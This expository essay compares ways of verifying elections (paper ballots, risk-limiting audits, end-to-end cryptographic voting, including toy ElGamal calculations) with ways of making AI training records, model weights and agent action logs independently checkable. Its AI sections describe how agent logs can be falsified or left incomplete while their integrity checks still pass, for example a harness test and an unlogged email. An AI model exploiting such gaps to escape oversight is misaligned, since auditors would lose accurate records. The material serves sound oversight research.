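# Paper Trails, End-to-End Cryptographic Verification and Independently Checkable AI System Logs

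## What makes a record independently checkable?

A record is independently checkable if a person can test it without trusting the people or software that produced it. People need such records when a computer reports a result that someone with a stake in it has reason to doubt. Elections are the most closely studied case. A scanner or touchscreen machine reports a winner and the losing side wants evidence, but no outsider can see what the software did with the votes. Election researchers have developed two main kinds of evidence, a paper record that voters can read and a cryptographic record that anyone can verify by computer. STAR-Vote, a voting system designed for Travis County, Texas, combined the two.

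AI raises a similar problem. Companies make claims about how they trained a model, which model they are running and what it did for its users, but most of the evidence is stored on their own computers.

### Software independence

In *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots*, Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues (2017) assume that nobody in an election deserves automatic trust, since voters, officials, equipment makers and outsiders may all want to cheat. An election therefore has to produce a correct result and also give the losers evidence that it is correct.

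Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, advises verifying "the election results, not the voting system", because inspecting the software cannot establish that the results are correct. One transposed pair of characters in a large program can cause errors at unpredictable times, and finding every such error would cost far more than elections have to spend. Test votes on election day are not enough either, since a conspirator could signal to malicious code whether a vote is a test. Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Declaration of Software Independence* that even if the program were flawless, someone would still have to guarantee that every machine ran only that program all day.

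Rivest and Wack (2006) named the idea "software independence" in a draft for American standard-setters. A voting system is software independent if an undetected software fault "cannot cause an undetectable change or error in an election outcome". A fault may still produce the wrong winner, but some available check must be able to expose it.

Rivest tests whether a voting system depends on its software with a thought experiment in which a cheat can secretly replace any of that software. The system fails if the cheat could then change the winner without fear of detection. A paperless touchscreen machine fails because its memory holds the only record of the votes, and the cheat's program writes to that memory. An optical scanner that reads paper ballots passes because people can count the same ballots by hand. The test also applies to other parts of an election. A voter sign-in list kept only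 electronically fails even when the ballots are paper, because nobody can independently check that the number of ballots matches the number of voters.

A system is *strongly* software independent if, in addition, officials can correct a detected error without rerunning the election. Paper ballots allow this because a full hand count can replace the scanner's result. A system that only detected errors, with no second record of the votes, would meet the basic definition, but officials could not determine the winner after finding an error.

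The idea has since entered federal standards. The voluntary guidelines of 2005 allowed software independence, and version 2.0 requires it, according to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *VVSG 1.0 vs. VVSG 2.0* (2025). The commission adopted the new wording, which also covers hardware faults, in February 2021.

Critics accept the principle of software independence but find its definition too loose. Jamroga and colleagues observe that a literal reading admits a system that rejects every result, since the definition doesn't penalise false alarms. They also tie the property to a particular set of audits. If a system's faults would show only under a test that no law requires and no county can afford, the system is software-independent in name only. Even with a verifiable system, an election is verified only if somebody carries out the checks.

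Appel and Stark (2020), in *Evidence-Based Elections*, call the notion "essential, but still too weak", because it matters who detects the fault. A voter who sees the wrong name on a machine-printed ballot has detected an error but cannot prove it to anyone. Appel and Stark prefer two stricter terms. A system is *contestable* if it can always produce public evidence against an outcome whenever faulty software has changed it. It is *defensible* if officials can produce convincing public evidence for a correct outcome, whatever the software did.

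### Five questions about any record

Software independence identifies one thing that people should not have to trust. As Bernhard and colleagues note, it leaves open what they should trust instead, and a paper system that loses track of its paper convinces nobody. Any record that is meant to stand in for trust in software, on paper or in code, has to answer five separate questions:

1. **Truth:** was the record true when its author wrote it?
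2. **Integrity:** has anyone changed it since?
3. **Completeness:** is anything missing?
4. **Computation:** did the reported result follow correctly from the records?
5. **Recovery:** can anyone restore the right result after a fault?

An election can go wrong in several ways. A touchscreen machine might print a name the voter did not choose, someone might alter ballots in a storeroom overnight, a ballot box might disappear, or the scanner might add up the votes wrongly. A hand count could correct the scanner's error, and a risk-limiting audit, which examines a random sample of the paper ballots, could show whether a hand count is necessary, but neither helps if the paper is false, altered or missing.

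Auditing standards in accounting have long distinguished *occurrence*, meaning that recorded events happened, from *completeness*, meaning that every event was recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to AI agents, which are AI models that take actions such as sending email. In an example constructed for teaching, a firm states that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. The agent's log for March passes every test for tampering and contains three emails with attachments. The mail gateway, a separate server that all outgoing mail must cross, recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Checking the three logged entries cannot show which of these happened.

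Zhao and colleagues compare two possible versions of March that leave identical entries in the agent's log. In one of them, the agent also sent an unapproved email that was never logged. An auditor who reads only that log must give the same verdict on both versions, and so can never safely confirm the firm's claim. Refuting the claim is easier, since one proven violation is enough. The same case includes a recovery fault, in which a storage migration destroys an hour of approval records and the auditor can no longer tell whether an email sent in that hour had approval. They insist that the right verdict there is "undecidable", because the email may have been approved even though no record of the approval survives.

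### The cryptographic tools

A **hash** function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length, called the file's fingerprint. With the common function SHA-256, the fingerprint of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Changing one letter produces a completely different value, and a good hash function makes it infeasible to find two files with the same fingerprint. The mail gateway in the example above computes a hash of every attachment it delivers, so an auditor can match each delivery to the agent's log without reading the documents.

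A **commitment** fixes a piece of data now and keeps it secret until later. Suppose Ann wants to predict the winner of an election secretly and prove her prediction afterwards. If she published only the hash of the candidate's name, anyone could discover the name by hashing every name on the ballot and comparing. So she picks a long random number *r*, publishes *c* = H(*r*, name), where H is the hash function, and reveals *r* and the name after the election. The commitment is *hiding* if other people can learn nothing about the name from *c*, and *binding* if Ann cannot find a different name and number that give the same *c*. Bernhard and colleagues describe a voting scheme in which the hiding holds against any computer, however powerful, and only the binding relies on a hard mathematical problem. Someone who solves that problem decades later still cannot learn the votes, and by then it is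 too late to change the count. Printing can also make a commitment binding, because once a voting system has printed an encrypted vote on a ballot, it cannot substitute a different one.

A **hash chain** extends the fingerprint to a growing log. For three entries, *h*₁ = H(entry 1), *h*₂ = H(*h*₁, entry 2) and *h*₃ = H(*h*₂, entry 3). Changing or deleting entry 1 changes *h*₁, and therefore *h*₂ and *h*₃, so anyone who kept the old *h*₃ can detect the change. Someone outside has to keep a copy of *h*₃, because an author who holds the only one can rewrite the log from the start and compute a new chain that verifies. *NovaFabric* (2026), a proposal for sealing the records of AI agents, traces the method to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents.

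The chain also protects entries that were false when they were written. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* on Aider, a *harness*, which is the program that runs an AI agent, calls tools for it and writes its log. They added a hash chain to the log, then made the harness falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence that the model never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs. This is expected of a tool that addresses only integrity, but vendors often offer tamper-evident logs as if they were audit trails.

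A **Merkle tree** gives a large set of records a single fingerprint and allows a quick check that any one record belongs to the set. For a set of eight records, the log's keeper hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs to get four values, then two, then a single *root*, which is the fingerprint. To prove that record 3 belongs to the set, its holder supplies three values: the hash of record 4, the combined hash of records 1 and 2, and the combined hash of records 5 to 8. The checker uses these and record 3 to recompute the root, then compares it with the original. The number of values grows with the logarithm of the number of records, so the proofs stay small. *Right to History* (2026), which applies the structure to AI agents, cites a demonstration with a log of 80 million events and a proof of 3 kilobytes. The public logs that monitor website certificates use the same structure.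 Such a proof shows that a record is in the tree, but it can't show whether other records were left out.

A **digital signature** ties a message to the holder of a secret key. The signer creates it with the secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. In the email example, a separate server signs each permission, which names the recipient and the hash of the attachment. The agent can present that permission but cannot forge one or alter the address. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks signed logs highest on a four-step scale of integrity, above hash-chained logs, append-only logs and logs with no protection, because outsiders can verify a signature without relying on the system that made it. If the agent's operator holds the secret key, however, the signature shows only that the operator vouches for the entry.

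A **zero-knowledge proof** convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ben is colour-blind and holds two balls that look identical to him, and Ann claims that one is red and the other green. Ben hides the balls behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ann then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red. Cryptographers have built proofs of this kind for computations, including one that can show that a published total follows from a set of encrypted votes without anyone opening them. Such a proof checks only the computation. If a machine encrypted the wrong name, the proof would not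 detect it. Voting systems need a different check for that, such as a cast-or-challenge test, in which the voter may demand that the machine open an encrypted vote instead of casting it.

All of these checks need a computer, but Jamroga and colleagues argue that this doesn't bring back the original problem, because the checking software differs from the voting software. If its inputs and purpose are public, anyone who doubts it can rewrite it from scratch.

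### Three kinds of AI system log

An AI system log is a record of what an AI system was or did. The term covers three rather different things.

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, through repeated computation on large amounts of data. A log of a training run would include the code, the data, the settings, intermediate copies of the weights and the computing power used. Outsiders might want to check whether a run stayed under an agreed size, or how much reinforcement learning (training by reward) followed it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes hardware that would confirm such claims without revealing the exact technical parameters.

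*Weights* are a finished object rather than a list of events, so the log may be only a stored copy or a dated fingerprint. Nobody can check a file of weights by reading it, as an election official can with a ballot. The log matters because tests of one model are not evidence about another. Zhao and colleagues ask for matching identifiers to support the claim that a deployed agent is the one its operator documented. These identifiers cover the model, the descriptions of the tools it can call, and controls such as approval steps.

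*Inference and agent actions.* Inference means running the trained model to produce an output. For a chatbot, the log contains the input and output text; for an agent, it also includes tool calls, approvals and retries. Whether such a log is useful depends on its details. Nian and colleagues give the example of an entry that shows an agent queried a database but omits the query and the answer.

Logs of this third kind are the most common and, so far, poorly protected. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework. Three kept their own append-only logs, and the other thirteen had nothing comparable. Logs can also lose entries without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, saved records that lacked some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs, because it rejected certain replies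 and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection.

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events, starting in December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that the article does not prescribe cryptographic protection, and describes a draft internet standard for agent logs with SHA-256 hash chains and optional signatures. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, an international standard in its final draft, sets out common requirements for logging events.

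### Who would audit, and what they may not see

The most likely auditors are private firms. In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to enact a law requiring independent audits of the developers of the most advanced models, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The annual audits begin in 2028, and the public will get a summary and a redacted report. An agent's buyers may also want to check the vendor's claims, and so may someone whose private data the agent has emailed to a stranger.

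Governments could also do the checking, though this is more demanding. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider rival states that must convince each other that they are keeping to a treaty. Verifiers would have to check that declared computing work was what its owner claimed and that there was no undeclared work. The second task is the completeness question at the scale of a country. Completeness is hard to check even for a single model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that the most promising way to monitor all of a model's inference is to confine its weights to a few guarded locations.

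Secrecy is an obstacle for each of these auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to have deep access, in some cases to the weights, and lists the obstacles. A company's weights, training data and internal tools are trade secrets that a competitor or a foreign state would like to steal. Privacy law restricts some datasets, and export controls may bar foreign nationals from seeing certain information. An auditor who works for several AI companies could pass one company's secrets to another.

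Election secrecy is stricter in one respect, because voters must not be able to prove how they voted even if they want to. Otherwise they could sell their votes. But only the link between a person and a ballot is secret, so once a ballot is in the box without a name on it, an official can show it to observers from every party. With AI systems, the material to be checked may itself be confidential. A chatbot transcript may identify the user in its first line, and an auditor who is allowed to copy a company's weights then has the model.

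## What can a voter-verifiable paper record prove, and where does it fail?

Paper is useful in an election because software cannot change it once the voter is holding it. It can show who won only if voters read it, officials guard it, and auditors compare a sample of it with the machine's results. It then gives strong evidence that the reported winner really won, though it may not confirm the exact number of votes. Its value as evidence also depends heavily on how the marks got onto the paper.

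### Three ways to make a paper record

On a *hand-marked ballot*, the voter fills in an oval next to a name and a scanner counts the ovals. No software comes between the voter and the mark. Voters make mistakes with a pen, but unreadable ballots are rare. *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters* (Appel, DeMillo and Stark, 2020) reports that after the recount of Minnesota's 2008 Senate race, officials could not assign 248 of about 2.9 million ballots to a candidate.

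Software still lays out the blank ballots, and someone could tamper with it to swap two names on the form. The scanner would then credit votes to the wrong candidate, because it reads the positions of the marks, not the names. A hand count would correct the result, because people would read the name beside each mark.

Some touchscreen machines print the voter's choices behind glass. The voter approves the printout and the machine drops it into a box. The count comes from the machine's memory, and the paper is kept for recounts. But the machine still controls the printer and the paper feed, so malicious software could print extra votes on the sheet after the voter last sees it.

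A *ballot-marking device* is a touchscreen computer that prints a ballot, which the voter carries to a separate scanner. These devices help voters who cannot use a pen, and they can offer many languages and every district's ballot at one polling place. The device can print the wrong name, but it can't alter the ballot once the voter is holding it. Some models combine the device and the scanner in one cabinet and pass the ballot back through the printer, so the machine can alter the ballot after the voter has checked it, as it can with a printout behind glass.

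### A risk-limiting audit, step by step

A risk-limiting audit uses the paper to check the count. Its *risk limit* is the largest chance that the audit will stop short of a full hand count when the reported winner lost. With a limit of 10%, a wrong result has at least a 90% chance of being corrected. The 10% applies only when the reported result is wrong, because the audit cannot harm a correct result as long as the paper is sound. People often misread it as the chance that the final result is wrong.

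The most efficient version compares individual ballots. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) gives an example with 10,000 ballots, where the machine reports 4,000 votes for the winner and 3,500 for the runner-up. The *diluted margin*, *m*, is the winner's lead divided by the number of ballots cast, including blank and invalid ones. Here it is 500/10,000, or 5%.

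1. Officials carry out a compliance audit. They check that the ballots sent to each polling place equal those cast, spoiled and left over, and they inspect seals and custody logs. They also need a *manifest*, a list of how many ballots each box contains. Appel and Stark insist that officials count the paper themselves for this, since otherwise the voting system would be checking itself.
2. Officials publish the machine's record of each ballot, or a commitment to it, in a form that leads to one particular sheet of paper. The records must add up to the reported totals. Fixing them before the draw prevents anyone from correcting only the records that auditors will look at.
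3. Someone rolls dice in public. The digits become the *seed* for a published formula that generates a list of ballot numbers. Anyone can rerun the formula, and nobody could have predicted the list. If the first box contains 230 ballots, number 254 is the 24th ballot in the second box.
4. Auditors fetch those ballots, read them by eye and compare each one with the machine's record.
5. If the sample is convincing, they stop. If not, they draw more ballots, and may end up counting all of them. A full hand count replaces the machine's result.

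At a 10% risk limit, auditors who find no discrepancies can stop after checking about 4.8/*m* ballots, where *m* is the margin. For a 5% margin, that is 4.8/0.05 = 96 ballots, the figure Lindeman and Stark give.

A rough calculation shows why 96 draws are enough. If the runner-up really won or tied, the machine must have overstated the lead by at least 500 votes. One misread ballot can account for at most two of those votes, so at least 250 ballots, or 2.5%, must be wrong. The chance that 96 random draws miss all of them is 0.975⁹⁶, or about 9%. By this calculation 91 draws would be enough, but the extra five let the audit continue after it finds an error instead of going straight to a full count.

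The complete rule takes errors into account:

*n* ≥ (4.8 + 1.4(*o*₁ + 5*o*₂ − 0.6*u*₁ − 4.4*u*₂)) / *m*

Here *n* is the number of ballots examined, *o*₁ and *o*₂ are the numbers of ballots on which the machine overstated the winner's lead by one or two votes, and *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the corresponding numbers for understatements. In the example, one stray mark that the scanner misread in the winner's favour raises the sample from 96 ballots to 124. A vote for the runner-up that the machine gave to the winner raises it to 236. The second error is much more alarming, because a working scanner should almost never make it.

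A smaller margin requires a larger sample, but the size of the electorate hardly matters. Appel and Stark calculate that about 80 ballots out of seven million could have confirmed who advanced from California's 2018 primary for governor, at a stricter risk limit of 5%. At a margin of 0.2%, the 10% limit requires 2,400 ballots even if every one matches.

Merced County, California, tried the method on its 2011 election for mayor, which had a diluted margin of 2.7%. The county's voting system could not report individual ballots, so a graduate student used his own software to produce a record of each one from scanned images of all 7,120 ballots, and the auditors checked those records. Four people each contributed two digits to the seed for the random sample. All 198 ballots in the sample matched the student's records.

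Many voting systems have lacked such records, and the alternatives usually require auditors to examine more ballots. In a *ballot-polling* audit, auditors check only whether a random sample favours the reported winner. Lindeman and Stark expect this to take 120 ballots if the winner has 60% of the vote, but 3,860 if the winner has 52%. Auditors can also recount whole batches. Georgia did so in 2022 and counted more than 231,000 ballot cards. Stark (2023) estimates that a newer method would have needed about 1,300.

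### When the paper goes missing or changes

This arithmetic assumes that a full hand count would find the right winner. Lindeman and Stark warn that the audit "might be mere theater" if officials cannot show that nobody altered, added or lost ballots. A full count of a corrupted paper record could even overturn a correct result.

Most threats to a paper record are low-tech. Anyone with a pen and a few minutes alone with the ballots can add a second mark to a hand-marked ballot and spoil the vote. Anyone with unsupervised access to a marking device can print extra ballots and swap them in later. Honest mistakes matter too, such as scanning one box twice or leaving another unscanned. In Cuyahoga County, Ohio, 9.6% of the paper tapes from the touchscreen machines in a 2006 primary were blank, illegible, missing or otherwise compromised, in one case because a worker had loaded the paper backwards.

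Good procedure makes tampering harder. Appel and Stark recommend numbered seals, surveillance video and at least two staff members with the ballots whenever the ballots are not locked away or under surveillance. These measures can reveal a broken seal or a shortfall of 50 ballots, but they cannot recover the missing votes. They also depend on people keeping honest logs of their own work, so outside observers need access to the logs and the storeroom.

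### Do voters notice a wrong printout?

Even perfect custody doesn't help if the ballot was printed wrong. Only the voter can catch that error, and for a long time nobody had measured how often voters using ballot-marking devices would catch it.

For *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020), Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues set up mock polling places in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They modified used voting machines to change one of 13 races on every printout. The 241 participants thought they were testing the usability of a new machine. An observer noted who looked at the printout for at least two seconds, and poll workers recorded who reported a problem.

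| What voters were given | Voters | Looked at printout | Told a poll worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 91 | 40% | 6.6% |
| Sign above the scanner | 30 | 13% | 6.7% |
| Reminder at check-in | 30 | 47% | 6.7% |
| After printing: told the paper is the official record | 25 | 92% | 16% |
| After printing: asked if they had reviewed each choice | 31 | 39% | 13% |
| List of candidates, and told the paper is the official record | 13 | 100% | 38% |
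| List of candidates, and asked if they had reviewed each choice | 21 | 95% | 86% |

The last result comes from only 21 people, whom the researchers had asked to vote for a random list of candidates. They may have checked more carefully because the names were not their own choices. Some participants who noticed the change blamed themselves.

*Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore, 2020) measured both how many voters check their printed ballots and how many of those who check notice errors. The researchers gave 108 people in the Houston area a list of candidates to vote for, then secretly altered their printed ballots. The ballots had 5 or 40 contests, with either one vote or 40% of the votes changed. Half of the experimental conditions included written and spoken reminders to check the paper. Only 25 participants (23%) examined the printout,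 including 44% of those who got reminders and 2% of those who did not. Of those 25, 19 found an error, so 17.6% of all participants detected a change.

A reminder gets voters to look at their printed ballots, but a written list seems to be what helps them find errors. In Ann Arbor, telling voters that the paper was the official record got 92% of them to look, yet only 16% reported the error. Kortum and colleagues therefore seem too hopeful in concluding that voters can check their ballots but mostly don't, so officials should concentrate on getting them to look. The Houston voters all had a list to compare with the printout, and most of the Ann Arbor voters did not. When Kortum (2022), in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, required participants to check against their list, they made only four errors over 1,440 contests.

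Real elections may differ because voters have more at stake, but the evidence from them is not encouraging. Appel and Stark cite a field study of a 2018 election in Tennessee in which 47% of voters did not inspect their printed ballots, and the rest spent an average of 3.9 seconds on 18 contests. Interviews and observations of 35 voters for NIST (2023), the American standards agency, also found no strong habit of checking.

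### Can anyone trust a marking device?

Suppose a hacked device changes 5% of the votes in one contest, 10% of voters check their ballots carefully, and half of those notice a change. Appel and colleagues calculate that one voter in 400 would then ask for a new ballot. None of them could prove what they had touched on the screen. If officials cancelled elections over complaints at that rate, a few dishonest voters could get any election cancelled. Even if officials believed the complaints, a recount would not help, because the false votes are on the paper. Appel and colleagues conclude that voters who can use a pen should not use these devices.

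Wallach, a computer scientist at Rice University, wrote *On the security of ballot marking devices* (2019) in reply to an early draft of their paper. Wallach argues that officials can keep the devices' advantages if they test them during the election. Testers would go to a polling place at random times, enter a known set of votes, check the printout and discard it. A wrong printout in such a test is solid evidence against the machine, unlike an ordinary voter's complaint. Officials could also watch for a rise in the number of ballots that voters reject.

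If a device alters a share *p* of ballots at random, *n* tests will catch it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1% and 240 tests, that is 91%. (Appel and colleagues print 5% beside this result, but their formula gives 91% only at 1%.) Their main objection to live tests is that the alterations need not be random. Malicious software could leave ballots unchanged when someone votes as quickly as a practised tester, or change only ballots in large type or a second language. Kortum and colleagues, who favour live tests, acknowledge the problem and suggest scripts that imitate the pace and choices of real voters. Appel and colleagues doubt that officials could ever model voters well enough.

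Counting rejected ballots can reliably detect an attack only if enough people vote. If voters normally reject 1% of ballots and an attack raises this to 1.3%, officials need about 28,300 votes, more than many counties have, to keep false alarms and missed attacks down to 1% each.

Bernhard and colleagues calculate how much checking by voters would be enough. Let *m* be the margin and *a* the share of voters who must complain before officials act. An attack just large enough to change the winner will trigger action if voters catch more than 2*a*/(*m* + 2*a*) of the errors. With a margin of 0.5% and a threshold of 1%, they would have to catch 80%. The required rate is much lower if few people use the devices, because an attacker must then alter a larger share of their ballots. In Maryland, where 1.8% of voters used them, it falls to 6.7%.

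The best practical answer to the dispute seems to be for most voters to mark their ballots with a pen, and for those who need devices to use well-tested ones. Wallach's tests are worth having because they could expose a faulty device, but they cannot recover the votes it changed. In a close election where everyone used the devices, the only remedy would be to vote again.

### Text for the voter, a barcode for the scanner

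Travis County planned to use STAR-Vote, a system that would link each paper ballot to an encrypted copy, but no company would build it. In 2018 the county contracted to buy ExpressVote marking devices instead, for first use in November 2019. According to Reporting Texas' *Travis County Clerk's Dream Voting System Gains New Life* (2019), the ExpressVote ballot carried the voter's choices twice, as text and as a barcode. The voter read the text, but the scanner counted the barcode.

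A hacked device could therefore print "Smith" in the text and encode "Jones" in the barcode. A voter who checked every word would see nothing wrong, and the scanner would count a vote for Jones. Wallach told Reporting Texas that this design was "widely considered to be a poor engineering decision".

An audit can catch this fraud if the auditors read the text on the paper. If the machine recorded a vote for Jones and the text shows Smith, the auditors expand the sample. Rescanning the barcodes would only repeat the error. The county clerk, Dana DeBeauvoir, planned an audit of the text for that first election. Appel and colleagues want the law to specify in advance which of the two votes is official, so that nobody can argue about it during a recount.

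The audit offers no protection if the device prints Jones in both the text and the barcode. The two then agree because the same software produced them. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which a single fault makes two supposedly independent records wrong in the same way.

### How much of the United States has paper, and who audits it

The Brennan Center estimated that almost a quarter of Election Day voters in 2016 used machines with no paper backup. Before the 2024 election, it estimated that nearly 99% of registered voters lived where a paper record was available. Bipartisan Policy Center's *United in Security* (2026) gives a lower figure of 96% (69% hand-marked ballots and 27% ballot-marking devices). Louisiana is the only state that still uses touchscreen machines with no paper trail, according to the MIT Election Lab.

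Audits have spread more slowly. As of August 2026, the MIT Election Lab counts seven states that require risk-limiting audits and 36 that require traditional ones, which generally check a fixed share of ballots or machines regardless of the margin. Texas officials and the Movement Advancement Project's *Risk Limiting Audits* both count 16 states that use risk-limiting audits. That total matches MIT's seven if one adds six states with pilot programmes and three that leave the choice to officials.

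Texas began its first mandatory statewide risk-limiting audit on 18 November 2026. It covers the Senate race, which the Democrat James Talarico won by 12 percentage points, as Radcliffe (2026) reports in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*. State officials rolled dice to choose the ballots. At that margin, a ballot-comparison audit with a 10% risk limit would need about 40 ballots from the whole state if they all matched their machine records. *Planning for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2026), the Texas Secretary of State's training slides for county officials, lists a chain of custody and voter-verifiable paper ballots as requirements for such an audit, though voters choose whether to read the paper.

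## What can end-to-end cryptographic verification prove, and where does it fail?

End-to-end verification relies less on officials than a paper audit does, which works only if they have guarded the ballots. The system publishes every vote in encrypted form, voters check that theirs is on the list, and anyone with a computer can check the count. This can give very strong evidence that the total follows from the recorded votes. It is weaker against a machine that encrypts the wrong name, because only voters can catch that, and few of them check. If the decryption keys are lost, there may be no result.

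### Three checks, and who can make them

*An Overview of End-to-End Verifiable Voting Systems* (Ali and Murray, 2016) describes a voter, Alice, who picks a candidate on a touchscreen and takes home an encrypted copy of her vote as a receipt. After the polls close, officials post all the receipts on a public website called the bulletin board. Three checks cover the vote from casting to counting.

| Check | Question | Who can make it |
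|---|---|---|
| Cast as intended | Does the encrypted vote contain the name Alice chose? | Only Alice, while she is voting |
| Recorded as cast | Is her receipt on the board, unchanged? | Alice, or anyone she gives a copy to |
| Counted as recorded | Does the announced total follow from the receipts on the board? | Anyone |

Alice's receipt must not prove how she voted. Early designs gave voters receipts that revealed their votes, and in 1994 Benaloh and Tuinstra pointed out that voters could use these receipts to sell their votes. Several later systems dropped receipts, but in 2004 the cryptographer David Chaum brought them back in encrypted form.

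A dishonest official could add encrypted votes for people who stayed at home, and all three checks would still pass. Ali and Murray therefore list a separate property, eligibility, which means that every vote came from someone entitled to cast it.

### Adding votes without opening them

Most verifiable systems encrypt votes with a method called ElGamal. In one version, multiplying the encrypted votes together gives an encrypted total, which officials can decrypt without decrypting any individual vote.

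In a toy election, all the arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 23. The public starting number, the *generator*, is 2. The election's secret key is 3, and its public key is 2³ = 8. To encrypt a vote *v* (1 for yes, 0 for no), the machine picks a random number *r* and computes *A* = 2ʳ and *B* = 2ᵛ × 8ʳ.

| Vote | *r* | *A* | *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2² = 4 | 2 × 8² = 128, which leaves 13 |
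| 0 | 4 | 2⁴ = 16 | 8⁴ = 4,096, which leaves 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 2³ = 8 | 2 × 8³ = 1,024, which leaves 12 |
| All three multiplied | | 512, which leaves 6 | 312, which leaves 13 |

The first and third voters both voted yes, but their encrypted votes look different because the machine used different random numbers. Anyone can compute the last row from the published votes. To decrypt it, the key holder raises 6 to the secret key, 3, and gets 216, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23. The key holder then divides 13 by 9, which in this arithmetic means finding the number that gives 13 when multiplied by 9. That number is 4, since 4 × 9 = 36, which leaves a remainder of 13. Because 4 is 2², the total is 2 yes votes.

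In a real election the modulus has hundreds of digits, and nobody knows a practical way to compute the secret key from the public key. Finding the total is still easy, because it cannot exceed the number of voters, so a computer can try every possibility.

Some systems use a *mixnet* instead. Several operators each shuffle the encrypted votes and remove one layer of encryption, so the votes come out readable but in an order that nobody can trace back to the voters. Each operator then has to prove that it did not replace any votes during the shuffle.

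### Sharing the key

Whoever holds the secret key can decrypt individual votes as well as the total. In *REACTIVE*, Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira describe how most systems divide this power among several *trustees*. In the simplest scheme, each trustee picks a secret and publishes the matching public value, and the election's public key is the product of those values. Suppose two trustees in the toy election pick 1 and 2. They publish 2¹ = 2 and 2² = 4, which multiply to 8, the same public key as before. To decrypt the total, the first trustee computes 6¹ = 6 and the second computes 6² = 36, which leaves 13 when divided by 23. The product of 6 and 13 is 78, which leaves 9, as before. The full secret key, 3, never existed on any one computer.

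A trustee who publishes last could choose a public value that cancels out the others' contributions, and would then know the whole key. To prevent this, each trustee must prove that they know the secret behind their published value. This precaution is easy to get wrong. Benaloh and colleagues show that one published election protocol lets two dishonest trustees out of three take control of the key without the honest one noticing. The voting system Belenios cites that protocol but adds its own proof, which Benaloh and colleagues show is secure.

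These attacks threaten the secrecy of the votes. They don't allow anyone to announce a false total, because a separate proof covers decryption.

### Proving that nobody cheated with the numbers

In the toy election, the key holder says that 6³ leaves a remainder of 9. Nobody else can repeat the calculation without knowing the secret key, 3. If the key holder announced 18 instead, the total would come out as 1, which is one yes vote too few.

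The proof works like this:

1. The key holder picks a random number, say 4, and publishes 2⁴ = 16 and 6⁴ = 1,296, which leaves 8.
2. A checker replies with a random challenge, say 2.
3. The key holder answers with 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. This does not reveal the 3, because the checker doesn't know the 4.
4. The checker tests two equations. The first uses the public key: 2¹⁰ and 16 × 8² both leave 12. The second uses the announced value: 6¹⁰ and 8 × 9² both leave 4.

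With 18 in place of 9, the second equation would fail, since 8 × 18² leaves a remainder of 16. A key holder who guessed the challenge in advance could rig the first step to fit, but the chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 11 here and negligible with the much larger numbers used in real systems. In practice, the challenge is a hash of the published values, so anyone can check the proof years later without having taken part.

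Each ballot also carries a proof that it contains either 0 or 1, without revealing which. Encrypted votes all look like random numbers, so without this proof a dishonest voter could encrypt 5 and add five votes to the total, or encrypt −1 and take one away. The proof consists of two proofs of the kind above, one for each possible vote. The voting device can fake a proof if it chooses the challenge beforehand, and it does this for the vote the voter did not cast. But the two challenges must add up to a number the device cannot control, so it can fake only one proof, and the other must be genuine.

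End-to-end verification depends on correct code. In 2019 Swiss Post, the state-owned postal company, published the source code of a new voting system. Researchers soon found a significant flaw in the part that lets outsiders check the count, according to the Federal Chancellery's *Media releases*. Another flaw affected the check for individual voters in a system that cantons were already using, and Swiss Post withdrew that system. Publication worked as intended, since outsiders found the errors, but the cantons had already held real votes with a faulty check.

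### The cast-or-challenge test

These proofs would not expose a vote for the wrong person, because it is still a valid 0 or 1. Alice also cannot decrypt her own ballot to check it.

The cast-or-challenge test, named after the cryptographer Josh Benaloh, gets round this by discarding the ballots that voters check:

1. Alice makes her choices, and the machine prints the encrypted ballot or a hash of it. The machine can no longer change what it has encrypted.
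2. Alice decides whether to cast the ballot or challenge it. The machine has no way of knowing in advance.
3. If she casts it, the printed value becomes her receipt.
4. If she challenges it, the machine reveals the random number it used. Alice, or anyone with a separate computer, repeats the encryption and compares. The ballot no longer counts, and she votes again.

The first ballot in the toy election is the pair (4, 13). When the machine reveals *r* = 2, Alice can confirm that a yes vote gives 2² = 4 and 2 × 8² = 128, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. If the machine had secretly encrypted a no, the second number would have been 18, and no value of *r* could make (4, 18) pass as a yes. In STAR-Vote, a voter would challenge a printed ballot by handing it back instead of putting it in the box.

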